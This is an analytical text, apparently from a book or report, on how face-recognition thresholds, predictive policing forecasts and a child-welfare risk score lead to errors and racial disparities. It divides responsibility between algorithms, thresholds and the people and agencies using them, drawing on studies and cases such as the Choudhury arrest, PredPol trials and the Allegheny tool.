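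| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 0.80: finds 99.0%, false positives 2.7% (White 0.04%, Black women 9.9%) | 0.90: finds 91.9%, no false positives |
| Idemia | 2212: finds 100%, false positives 2.0% (White 1.5%, Black women 3.8%) | 3500: finds 100%, no false positives |

Setting the threshold to avoid false positives loses true matches with Cognitec, but not with Idemia in this test. The left-hand column also shows that the two algorithms make roughly as many false positives overall, but Idemia spreads them much more evenly across demographic groups. A careless threshold can still undo much of this benefit. At a threshold of 2010, Idemia's false positive rate for Black women is 9.1%, close to Cognitec's rate at a threshold of 0.80.

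Dividing Cognitec's false positives between model and threshold raises a problem that the invented agency did not have. The two algorithms score on different scales, so nobody can change the model and leave the threshold where it was. Analysts have to decide which Idemia setting corresponds to 0.80, and the answer determines the result:

- **Same share of true matches.** At 6040, Idemia finds 99.0% of true matches, as Cognitec does at 0.80, and makes no false positives. Changing the model alone would have prevented all of them.
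- **Same rate of false positives.** Changing the model alone then prevents none of them, by construction. It finds slightly more true matches and spreads the errors differently.

If the other possible change is setting the threshold to 0.90, a Shapley division would assign the model half of the false positives in the first case and none in the second. Matching on true matches seems closer to what the police would have done, because forces objected to losing leads. But the better algorithm is a fair baseline only from the date the Home Office could have had it running. In September 2024, police chiefs could immediately change the threshold but not the algorithm.

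### How far the test carries over

The real database holds 19 million images, about 100 times as many as the laboratory's, so the algorithm has many more chances to find a lookalike. If every image had the same independent chance of causing a false match, the test's false positive rate of 0.2% would rise to about 19% in the real database. That is probably too high, since false matches cluster around certain faces, but the laboratory's percentages clearly can't be used as estimates for police searches.

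The test photographs were also much better than most CCTV stills. Faces were in focus and fully in frame, and photographers discarded blurred shots. Poor pictures can lower the scores of true matches, so a threshold that misses 8% of them in the laboratory might miss far more in practice. This could explain part of the fall from 56% to 14%, and it is the best technical argument the forces have. Poor pictures may also mean that Idemia's perfect range does not hold in real cases.

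The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces use now. The government summary says only that the operational setting returns over 99% of true matches, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the laboratory's table. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match, well above the earlier 56%. A lower threshold could explain the increase, but so could a larger database or a different way of counting.

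The laboratory did not test the people who review the candidates, so its results cannot show how many false matches the police would catch.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. They held him for nearly ten hours and released him at 2am. Wilding and Booth report the case in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

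The police had kept his photograph from 2021, when officers arrested him after he had been attacked on a night out. They released him without further action. If they had deleted the photograph, no algorithm or threshold could have produced the match. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the database includes large numbers of other people who were never charged.

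The algorithm then matched him with the burglar on CCTV. The police could run the same picture through the Idemia algorithm to see whether it also returns him. The result would be better evidence about his case than the 4.0% false positive rate for Asian people, which is an average measured in a laboratory at one setting.

As at the invented agency, the log could show whether the threshold mattered. The 2024 reversal put him on the list only if his score lies between the current threshold and the higher one that police chiefs briefly adopted. Checking this requires his score and both thresholds, and the police have published neither threshold.

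After the match, officers compared the pictures. Mr Choudhury says that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard, and that only the curly hair was similar. He also says that the officers who came to interview him told him they knew from the images that he was not the suspect. If he is right, a competent check would have prevented the arrest, and the check was the weakest step in the process. A fair test would be to mix the two pictures in with other pairs, show them to officers who have not heard about the match, and count how many say the two pictures show the same man.

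A visual check is also less independent than it sounds. The software has picked the closest faces out of 19 million images, so even the wrong candidates will tend to resemble the suspect. Police guidance therefore asks for corroboration from other sources. Mr Choudhury offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but officers still took him into custody for ten hours. A higher threshold might have prevented the visit, but detaining him was the officers' decision.

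Thames Valley Police gave two explanations for the arrest. It told Mr Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It told reporters that the arrest was based on the officers' own visual assessment after the match, and denied that it was unlawful. Both explanations can be true, because the arrest depended on both the match and the officers' check. But an officer used the first as a reason to do nothing locally, telling Mr Choudhury that there was no need to raise the case for wider learning because facial recognition was already under review at a strategic level.

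He now has a second custody photograph, which gives future searches another chance to return him.

### What the inspectors found

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services published that review in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the inspectors found that some investigators using retrospective facial recognition (RFR) "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action.

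These findings weaken the main defence of the lower threshold. The Home Office had argued that human review protects people from the algorithm's bias, but some reviewers did not know what they were supposed to do. The inspectors did not report a rate, so the share of wrong candidates that gets past review is unknown. An investigator who treats a match as more than a lead has made a mistake, but a force that let them review results without making sure they knew this deserves much of the blame.

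The inspectors also found users submitting images that were blurred or showed several faces, which makes the results less reliable. An error from such a search would look like a model failure in the statistics, even though a different picture might have prevented it. Forces had also kept custody images that they should have deleted.

A year earlier, the same inspectorate had urged police forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition and to search available images before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Some of the extra searches will solve crimes, but others will be for people who are not in the database, and every candidate those searches return will be wrong.

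The replacement system is late or nearly late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests early in 2026 and told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm should be in use that year. After Mr Choudhury's arrest it described the system as still under development, and in November the inspectors were still reporting bias in the algorithm. That month, in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the government said it would legislate for police use of the technology and create an independent body with powers to enforce standards. According to CaraComp, the inspectors had found that police do not always log their searches. If police had to record each search, with the candidates' scores and the threshold in force, someone in Mr Choudhury's position could find out whether a different threshold would have prevented the arrest.

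## Is over-policing caused by the crime forecast or by what police do with it?

Face matching starts with a crime that has already happened, whereas predictive policing software tries to forecast where the next crime will happen or who will be involved. Police decide how to respond to the forecast, including whom to stop or arrest, and they can send large numbers of officers to a neighbourhood without any software. Critics nonetheless blame the software for over-policing, meaning more police attention than the crime in an area or a person's own conduct would justify.

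The best-known system for forecasting places is PredPol, which treats crimes like earthquakes that raise the risk of aftershocks nearby. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the crime rate in area r at time t:

**λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))**

Here μ_r is the area's background rate, and the sum adds a boost for each earlier incident, at time tᵢ. The size of the boost depends on θ, and ω controls how quickly it fades. Police patrol as many of the highest-ranked areas as they have officers for, so the number of officers sets the threshold.

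Other systems produce lists of people. Both kinds leave important choices to the police, as two programmes discussed below illustrate.

| Policy choice | Places: Los Angeles trial, 2011–13 | People: Chicago pilot, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| What to predict | Burglary, car theft and theft from cars | Who will be a homicide victim |
| How many to flag | 20 boxes a day in each police division, each 500 by 500 feet | 426 people, chosen from those with high scores |
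| Police time | Whatever officers could spare | Up to district commanders |
| What to do | Patrol the boxes | Almost no guidance |

### Drug records in Oakland

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and used public health surveys to estimate where drug users lived. The police had recorded drug crime mainly in a few places, but the surveys suggested that drug use was much more widespread, according to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's summary, *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that the algorithm would have sent police to places where they would target Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

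Critics objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replies that she and Isaac chose drugs because surveys measure drug use without relying on police data. Critics also objected that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum answers that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. Home addresses are therefore a reasonable but rough proxy for where people use drugs.

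Lum also says that any reasonable model would have made similar predictions from the same records, so the result is not a criticism of PredPol in particular. If she is right, the racial gap in the simulation comes mostly from past enforcement and the choice to forecast drug crime. This is label bias, so a more accurate algorithm would not have helped.

### When the forecast learns from patrols

The feedback argument is that a crime forecast can get worse with use. Police patrol an area the forecast flags and find crimes there. Those crimes enter the records, while similar crimes elsewhere go unnoticed. The next forecast then ranks the patrolled area higher, and police go back.

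Ensign and colleagues model predictive policing as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day someone draws a ball, and an officer patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The standard for success is that each area's share of the police should match its share of the crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn does not correct a biased starting split. An area that starts with 60 of 100 balls will on average keep 60% of the patrols, however long the process runs. If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol.

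How fast this happens matters as well. Suppose police make 1,000 patrols a year and find a crime on 10% of patrols in area A and 11% in area B. They start with an equal split, then each year divide the patrols in proportion to the records. B's fair share is 52%. Ignoring chance, its actual share would be:

| What the forecast learns from | After 10 years | After 20 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
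| Only last year's patrol finds | 72% | 87% | 100% |
| All patrol finds, plus 100 old records in each area | 54% | 55% | 100% |
| Last year's patrol finds and residents' reports, weighted equally | 54% | 54% | 54% |

The runaway result depends on the assumption that every new record comes from a patrol. The loop doesn't run away when residents' reports are included. If the forecast uses a long history of records, the runaway loop would take far longer to develop than any police force is likely to use the software.

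Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with Oakland data, starting with 609 balls for the neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents, 379 for the runner-up and 7 for a randomly chosen one. They compared the top neighbourhood with each of the other two. Based on estimated drug use, the top neighbourhood should have received 57% of patrols against the runner-up and 61% against the random one. When only data from patrols updated the urn, the top neighbourhood received every patrol in both comparisons. If reports are given equal weight, their formula implies about 60% and 66%, which is still too much but not a runaway result.

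That result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Lum points out that reporting varies between communities, and a forecast trained on uneven reports will be biased even without a feedback loop. In simulations, Ensign and colleagues found that PredPol seemed susceptible to runaway feedback even with many reports from residents.

They also found a remedy that changes the data instead of the algorithm. Before updating the forecast, police discard some of the crimes that patrols discover: 90% in an area that gets 90% of patrols, and 10% in an area that gets 10%. With this correction, the simulated forecasts moved towards the true rates. A developer or police department that knows about the problem and still feeds in uncorrected patrol data therefore bears some responsibility for the loop.

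### Algorithm days and analyst days

Neither Oakland simulation used forecasts that police had acted on, a limitation The Markup (2021), a news organisation, noted in Lum and Isaac's study. Field trials provide better evidence about what happens in practice. In trials in Los Angeles and Kent, England, algorithmic forecasts captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those of human analysts (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015, *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*).

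In Los Angeles, officers in three divisions received a map of 20 boxes to patrol each day. The map came from either a forecasting algorithm or an analyst, chosen at random, and officers did not know which. At average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts'. Only the 7.4% drop was statistically significant, and the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

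Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used the same trial to study arrests. They found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of people arrested on the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. (Brantingham and Mohler are co-founders and directors of PredPol, as the published version of the study discloses.)

The boxes look less reassuring when the figures for the three divisions are added together. The figures for algorithm days include an adjustment for one division that had fewer such days.

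| Arrests inside the boxes | Analyst days | Algorithm days |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 82 | 182 |
| Latino people | 67 | 112 |
| White people | 20 | 32 |
| Total | 169 | 326 |

Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled, and 100 of the 157 additional arrests were of Black people. The statistical test measured changes in the ethnic mix of arrests, so it could not detect a harm that grew for every group at once. Total arrests across the divisions did not rise significantly, which suggests that the algorithm mainly changed where police made arrests. The division-wide comparison is also a weak test of the maps, because about 94% of arrests on algorithm days happened outside the boxes.

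Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the higher crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per reported crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in one division and did not change significantly in the other two. If their explanation is right, the increase happened because the forecast sent officers to places where they had more reasons to arrest people, not because officers became more aggressive there.

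None of this shows that either kind of map was fair. Suppose a neighbourhood has 30% of a city's burglaries, but analysts give it 60% of the patrols out of habit. If an algorithm also gives it 60%, a trial will find no difference, and the neighbourhood will be over-policed whichever map officers use. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot determine whether the arrests were systemically biased. Testing that would require another baseline, such as patrols allocated using an independent survey of crime victims. They also lacked data on stops and searches that did not lead to arrest.

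The trial could not test the feedback argument either. Both kinds of day shared the same history of crime records, so any feedback loop that built up over months would have affected both. The forecasts also used reported burglaries and thefts, for which the loop should be weaker. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if police switch to arrest data or to crimes where officers have more discretion. This is close to Lum's position, so much of the apparent dispute is about which crimes police choose to forecast.

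Real PredPol forecasts have still fallen more heavily on some groups than others. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the software recommended patrols in neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population and twice its low-income population, according to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). PredPol says that its algorithm uses no race data, but location and past crime can still reproduce a racial pattern. The pattern alone doesn't show that the forecasts were wrong, since those neighbourhoods may also have had more burglaries. Extra patrols can also benefit residents. In *Algorithmic Policing* (2021), Jabri found that patrols sent by an algorithm reduced serious property crime in a large urban jurisdiction.

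### One forecasting method, two police commands

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a randomised trial in 2012 that shows how much the response to a forecast can vary. Each month a statistical model estimated the chance of a property crime in every 400-foot square of three districts. Maps marked squares with a 40–60% chance in orange and those above 60% in red. In three control districts, police targeted places with recent clusters of property crime. Both groups had overtime money for special operations.

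Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood of RAND, a research organisation, evaluated the trial and found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. Commanders were supposed to agree on a common strategy at monthly meetings, but the meetings never took place. Two commands ended up running quite different programmes:

| | Districts A and B | District C |
|---|---|---|
| Whom officers looked for | People breaking local ordinances or acting suspiciously | Truants and people acting suspiciously |
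| What they asked about | Property crime | Drugs |
| Patrol cars | Two officers each, free from routine calls | One officer each, also answering calls |
| Officer hours per district | 2,031 | 1,172 |

In the first four months, property crime in Districts A and B fell by a statistically significant 35% compared with their control districts. District C had no significant change. Monthly effort later fell by more than 60%, and the early reduction in crime did not last.

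RAND warns that a single command's results cannot establish why crime fell, so the drop in A and B does not show that the strategy there worked. The overall null result is just as hard to attribute. The trial may have been too small to detect an effect, police may have carried out the programme badly, or the forecasts may have added little to ordinary crime maps. Shreveport does not prove that the model failed, because either of the first two explanations could account for the result.

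Responsibility for individual stops is clearer. If an officer in District C stopped a teenager for truancy in a red square, the officer was on that street partly because of a forecast of property crime, but the command had decided to look for truants.

A better way to separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the police response is to keep the forecast the same and randomly vary the response. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that compared several patrol strategies in predicted crime areas. Such trials need a lot of data because the areas are small and have few crimes, even in a big city.

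### Chicago's list of people

In late 2013 a Chicago police commander made an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man on the police department's Strategic Subject List, and warned him not to commit any further crimes. McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police, according to Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), as reposted by the AI Incident Database.

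The first version of the list estimated people's risk of being killed by counting how many people arrested with them, or with their co-arrestees, had later become homicide victims. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, studied what happened to the 426 people on the list over the following year. Three of them were among the city's 405 homicide victims. Their risk was more than 200 times that of residents with no criminal record, but over 99% of them were not killed.

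Whether that many false positives are acceptable depends on what police do with the list. Offering help to 426 people might be well worth doing if it saves a few lives, but treating them all as suspects is much harder to justify, especially when the score was meant to identify potential victims.

District commanders got no specific guidance on how to use the list. Saunders and colleagues watched 48 presentations at meetings where commanders answered for their districts' results, and more than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. Most districts simply told officers to make contact with the people on it. People on the list were about 50% more likely to have a recorded police contact than similar people who were not on it, but no less likely to be shot or killed.

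They were also an estimated 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is shaky because it rests on nine arrests in the listed group and five in the comparison group, and because the police had not assigned people to the list at random. The extra contact explained almost none of the difference. According to the department, officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. If so, the arrests may have solved real crimes, but they resulted from using a list of potential victims as a list of suspects. Giving the same scores to social workers would not have led to those arrests.

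Feedback loops can affect people as well as places, since more police contact can lead to more arrests and a higher score. The pilot found no significant increase in arrests overall, but later versions of the model relied heavily on arrest records. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) criticised those versions for counting arrests that never led to a conviction.

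By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores. They could include someone arrested for speeding but not a gunshot victim who had never been arrested. The department introduced a new model in January 2019, after nearly two and a half years without updating the scores. All sworn personnel could see the scores, which also appeared in arrest reports. Police also used them to select people for targeted busts, according to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*.

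One district commander told the inspectors that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but only 16.3% were confirmed gang members in the department's data. An officer who treated everyone with a score as a gang member would have made a serious mistake. Most of the blame would belong to the department, because it had not updated its training material since the third version of the model, and two commanders knew of no formal training at all.

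### Ending the forecasts

Chicago shut down its risk models in November 2019. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland's city council voted to ban it in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. A ban removes the forecast's contribution to over-policing, but police still have to decide where to patrol, and they may go back to using analysts' maps that have the same biases.

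The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the programme of warning visits, one of the main uses of the list, continued after the models ended. People whom police refer to the programme by other means can still face harsher charges if officers arrest them again.

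## Who decides which families are investigated when a hotline uses a risk score?

The child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, required staff to investigate families with the highest risk scores unless a supervisor decided otherwise. Chicago, by contrast, gave its police commanders a list of people and almost no guidance. The county agency has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page. It was the first tool of its kind in child welfare.

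### From a phone call to an investigation

State law requires the agency to investigate every allegation of abuse, regardless of its risk score. For the other 85% of reports, which mostly concern neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor reviews the recommendation.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how a hotline screener uses the risk score. The screener reviews the allegations and the county's records on the household, then runs the tool. For each child, the model estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the agency investigates. The tool converts this into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

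The score is a rank, not a probability. Each value covers 5% of the children in the developers' test data, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5% for predicted risk. Even so, courts remove fewer than half of the children who score 20, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, an ACLU audit of the tool by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues.

| Part of the process | Setting | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
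| Reports the score can affect | Those the agency is free to turn away | State law |
| Outcome predicted | Court-ordered removal within two years | The developers, under contract to the county |
| Data | Hundreds of items from public records | The county supplied the records and the developers selected the items |
| Scale | 20 bands of equal size | The developers |
| Household rule | The highest score of any child | The developers, building on a county policy of assessing every child |
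| Threshold and default | Investigate at 18 or above | The county, with the developers |
| Final decision | Investigate or not | The screener and the supervisor |

The county has changed its rules for using the score more than once. At first, a removal score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could still cancel it. In November 2018 the county added a low-risk rule, which recommended against investigating low-scoring families with older children. The rule initially covered 4% of reports, but in October 2019 the county widened it to families with scores up to 12 and no child under seven.

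Screeners no longer see a number for families covered by either rule. They see "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol", and the software preselects the matching decision. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) notes that supervisors regularly override these defaults. For families covered by neither rule, the screener sees a number and no recommendation.

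### Wrong scores on the screen

For part of the tool's first year and a half, faulty database queries returned zeros for information that was in a family's records, so some screeners saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to test whether people using a tool can catch its errors. Showing screeners wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical. They recalculated the score each family should have had and compared it with the score screeners saw, and most of the errors were small.

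Screeners relied on more than the displayed score when deciding which families to investigate. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

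Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. The overall rate was about 45%, so the wrong label may have caused some of these investigations, though many of the mislabeled families probably had fairly high correct scores too.

These results are much more encouraging than those of the heart-sound experiment, in which physicians accepted wrong answers from a failing AI. The screeners were better able to check the tool because the correct records were available in another system, and they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. If the county had cut off access to the records to save time, it would have removed the main safeguard, and screeners could hardly be blamed for the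 errors that followed.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence about model errors in general. First, some mismatches arose because records changed after the call, such as when staff identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator. An investigation could itself cause such a change, which would make screeners look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the faulty queries. Second, the main comparison treats the recalculated score as correct. If the model gives too much weight to a parent's old jail record, the recalculated score has the same flaw, and a screener who agrees with it has not caught the error.

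### One child's score becomes the household's

Gerchick and colleagues looked for flaws in the tool's design. They give the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the five-year-old, but the 15-year-old's score of 18 places the whole family under the high-risk protocol. If the tool displayed the score of the child in the report, the screener would see a score of 5.

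The scale is designed so that 15% of children in the test data score 18 or more. Under the household rule, the high-risk label applies to 33% of households with a Black member and 20% of other households. When the ACLU team compared individual children, similar percentages of Black and non-Black children received each score at most score levels, so much of the gap appears only when the tool groups the scores by household. Larger families do not explain the gap, because Black households also had higher scores than other households with the same number of children.

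Giving a family the score of its highest-scoring child is reasonable, since an investigator who visits a home has to consider every child in it. A teenager in danger should not go unnoticed because the caller mentioned a younger brother. But the rule lowers the effective threshold for families with several children, and a county that adopts it might want to raise the nominal threshold to compensate. The developers tested the model mostly on individual children, so their accuracy figures are for a different policy from the one in use.

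Some of the data raise a similar issue. The tool records whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, even without a conviction. This is true for 65% of reports about Black households and 40% of others. For juvenile probation records, the figures are 27% and 9%. When Gerchick and colleagues retrained the model without the probation data, its AUC, which measures how well it ranks cases, barely changed, from 0.739 to 0.737. They conclude that including the data is a policy choice, since accuracy does not require it. That seems right, though the AUC averages over the whole ranking, so a small change in it can still move many families across the threshold of 18.

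Mental-health records have a similar effect. Among people who were otherwise identical in the model's data, those linked to an alleged perpetrator with such a record scored up to three points higher. The public databases do not record treatment that families pay for privately. HRDAG (2023), which worked with the ACLU on the audit, warns that such indicators cast "permanent suspicion" on families who cannot remove them. The US Justice Department has examined the tool over possible discrimination against people with disabilities (Associated Press, cited in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, 2024), but does not seem to have announced a result.

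The ACLU team asked the county for comment twice before publishing its audit and got no reply. The audit mainly concerns a version of the tool that the county has since replaced, although several design choices remain. In its 2024 paper, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services defends the tool mainly by comparing it with the earlier process, in which screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones. The tool's own scores determine which cases count as lowest or highest risk, so this evidence will not persuade anyone who distrusts the scores. The county also says that many of the concerns parents, lawyers and social workers raised in discussion groups "did not appear justified".

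Screeners told researchers that they did not know which data the tool used, and some reran it with slightly different inputs to work out how it behaved. Some also felt pressure to follow it. The county accepts this criticism and has promised better training and feedback on overrides.

### Two baselines for the racial gap

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with a simulation in which the score alone determined who was investigated (*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, GroupLens, 2022). The gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children was 9 percentage points with the workers and would have been 20 under the tool alone. The county has no default for families in the middle of the scale, so anyone simulating the tool alone has to choose one, and the size of the simulated gap partly depends on that choice.

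Rittenhouse and colleagues call the exercise "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They use 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to compare screeners who had the tool with screeners before 2016, who did not. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. After it was introduced, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among families with similar reports and the same score, the gap narrowed by 48%, from 6.4 points to 3.3.

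Both findings can be true because they use different baselines. Screeners with the tool produced a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone, and a smaller gap than screeners produced without it.

Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool and disclose this in the paper. Their design assumes that the gap would have followed the same trend without the tool. The overall gap fell sharply in the year the tool arrived but later widened again. Among the highest-scoring families, which the software marks for investigation by default, the gap fell by 65% and stayed down. The researchers think this default drove much of the improvement. If so, the credit belongs largely to a policy choice, as with the bail recommendations in Kentucky.

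The evidence is now weaker than the county's own papers suggest. Its 2024 paper gives the reduction among the highest-scoring families as 83%, a figure from an earlier draft. The county also summarises an evaluation by Stanford researchers in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). After the county introduced the tool, the share of investigated children whose families had a case opened fell by 20%. That share also fell by 18.4% among abuse reports, where the score plays no part in the decision, so other changes at the agency probably caused most of the drop.

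### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial that avoids that problem, in a Colorado county that the Allegheny agency identifies as Larimer. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning, read out each report and decide together whether to investigate. They were given a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal within two years, as in Allegheny, but with no threshold and no default. The model used only older records and demographic details, not the new allegation.

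From November 2020 to March 2022, a computer assigned each household at random to have its scores shown or hidden, and the household kept that status if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the first report.

| Outcome | Scores hidden | Effect of showing scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
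| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | 21% fewer | 0.068 |
| Index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment | 0 (average) | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | 60% fewer | 0.004 |

The reduction in injuries would matter a great deal if it held up elsewhere, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The last row has the lowest p-value, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that test in advance.

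Surprisingly, the workers achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones, even though they recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. When the scores were visible, children the teams decided not to investigate had less harm afterwards, although this result was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

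When the teams could see a score, they wrote more in their notes about who lived in the household and had custody, and about whether the family's situation was new or long-standing. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history, which let the teams give more attention to the present allegation. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

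It would be hard to divide this benefit between the model and the workers, because the workers achieved it with the score available but did not follow the score. In Allegheny, by contrast, where the highest scores came with a default, the share of families investigated among those who qualified for the "mandatory" label rose from 58% to 71% after the tool arrived. The two counties differ in many other ways, but this suggests that the default changes behaviour at the top of the scale more than the score does.

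The evidence on disparities is weaker. Black, Hispanic and low-income children, and girls, suffered more harm than other children when the scores were hidden. Showing the scores cut these gaps by 50 to 80%, but none of the reductions is statistically significant. The county's summary of the Stanford evaluation marks a Colorado reduction in hospitalisation gaps as significant, but Grimon and Mills have since found a software error in a test they used in earlier drafts. They report that low-scoring Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than similar children to be investigated when the scores were hidden, and about equally likely when they were visible. The size of this effect is very uncertain because only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

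A similar tool had a smaller effect in another large county in the western United States. The county's software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, and Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) compared the two in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. Workers who could see the scores investigated slightly fewer low-risk families, though this effect faded over time. The researchers found no effect on higher-risk families.

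### Removal is not the same as abuse

All these tools predict what the child-welfare system will do. A court must order a removal, but the agency investigates first, and the model predicts removal largely from the family's earlier contact with the agency. A family can therefore get a higher score because the agency has watched it more closely, much as a neighbourhood can get a higher crime forecast because police patrol it more heavily. The ACLU team asks how anyone can count the tool's errors when the tool influences the outcome used to identify them. Errors are also harder to count because abuse that nobody reports never enters the data, a problem known as selective labels.

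The developers had reasons for choosing to predict removal. The first version of the tool also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the county dropped that outcome because it could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is a stronger sign of severe concern than most of what an agency records. The best evidence for using it comes from Colorado, where children with higher scores had more of the kinds of hospital visits linked to maltreatment, and Grimon and Mills found the same pattern across racial and income groups. The score is therefore informative about harm, but this doesn't show that it measures maltreatment equally well for everyone, because poverty can also send a child to hospital.

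Which investigations count as wrongful depends on the outcome used to judge them. Rittenhouse and colleagues define a false positive as either an investigation after which no child enters foster care within six months or one that substantiates no allegation. After the county introduced the tool, 35.6% of all reports about white children were false positives under the first definition and 17.8% under the second. Among families whom the software marks for investigation by default, the false positive rate rose under the first definition and fell under the second. This default is the county's most important rule, and whether it increased or reduced wrongful investigations depends on which of the county's own decisions, foster care placement or substantiation, is treated as the truth.

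Neither definition is satisfactory. A family can benefit from an investigation that ends with help at home, and an agency can remove a child it should have left with its parents. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that removal decisions can be mistaken or biased, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, so trends before and after its introduction remain informative. That is a fair defence of a comparison over time, but it does not address a parent's objection that the removals used to train the model were unjust.

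Hospital records provide a partial check because the agency does not produce them. In Colorado, they showed an improvement, while the agency's own data showed no significant effect of displaying the scores on removals or further reports. An agency that judged the tool only by its own decisions might have concluded that it had no effect.

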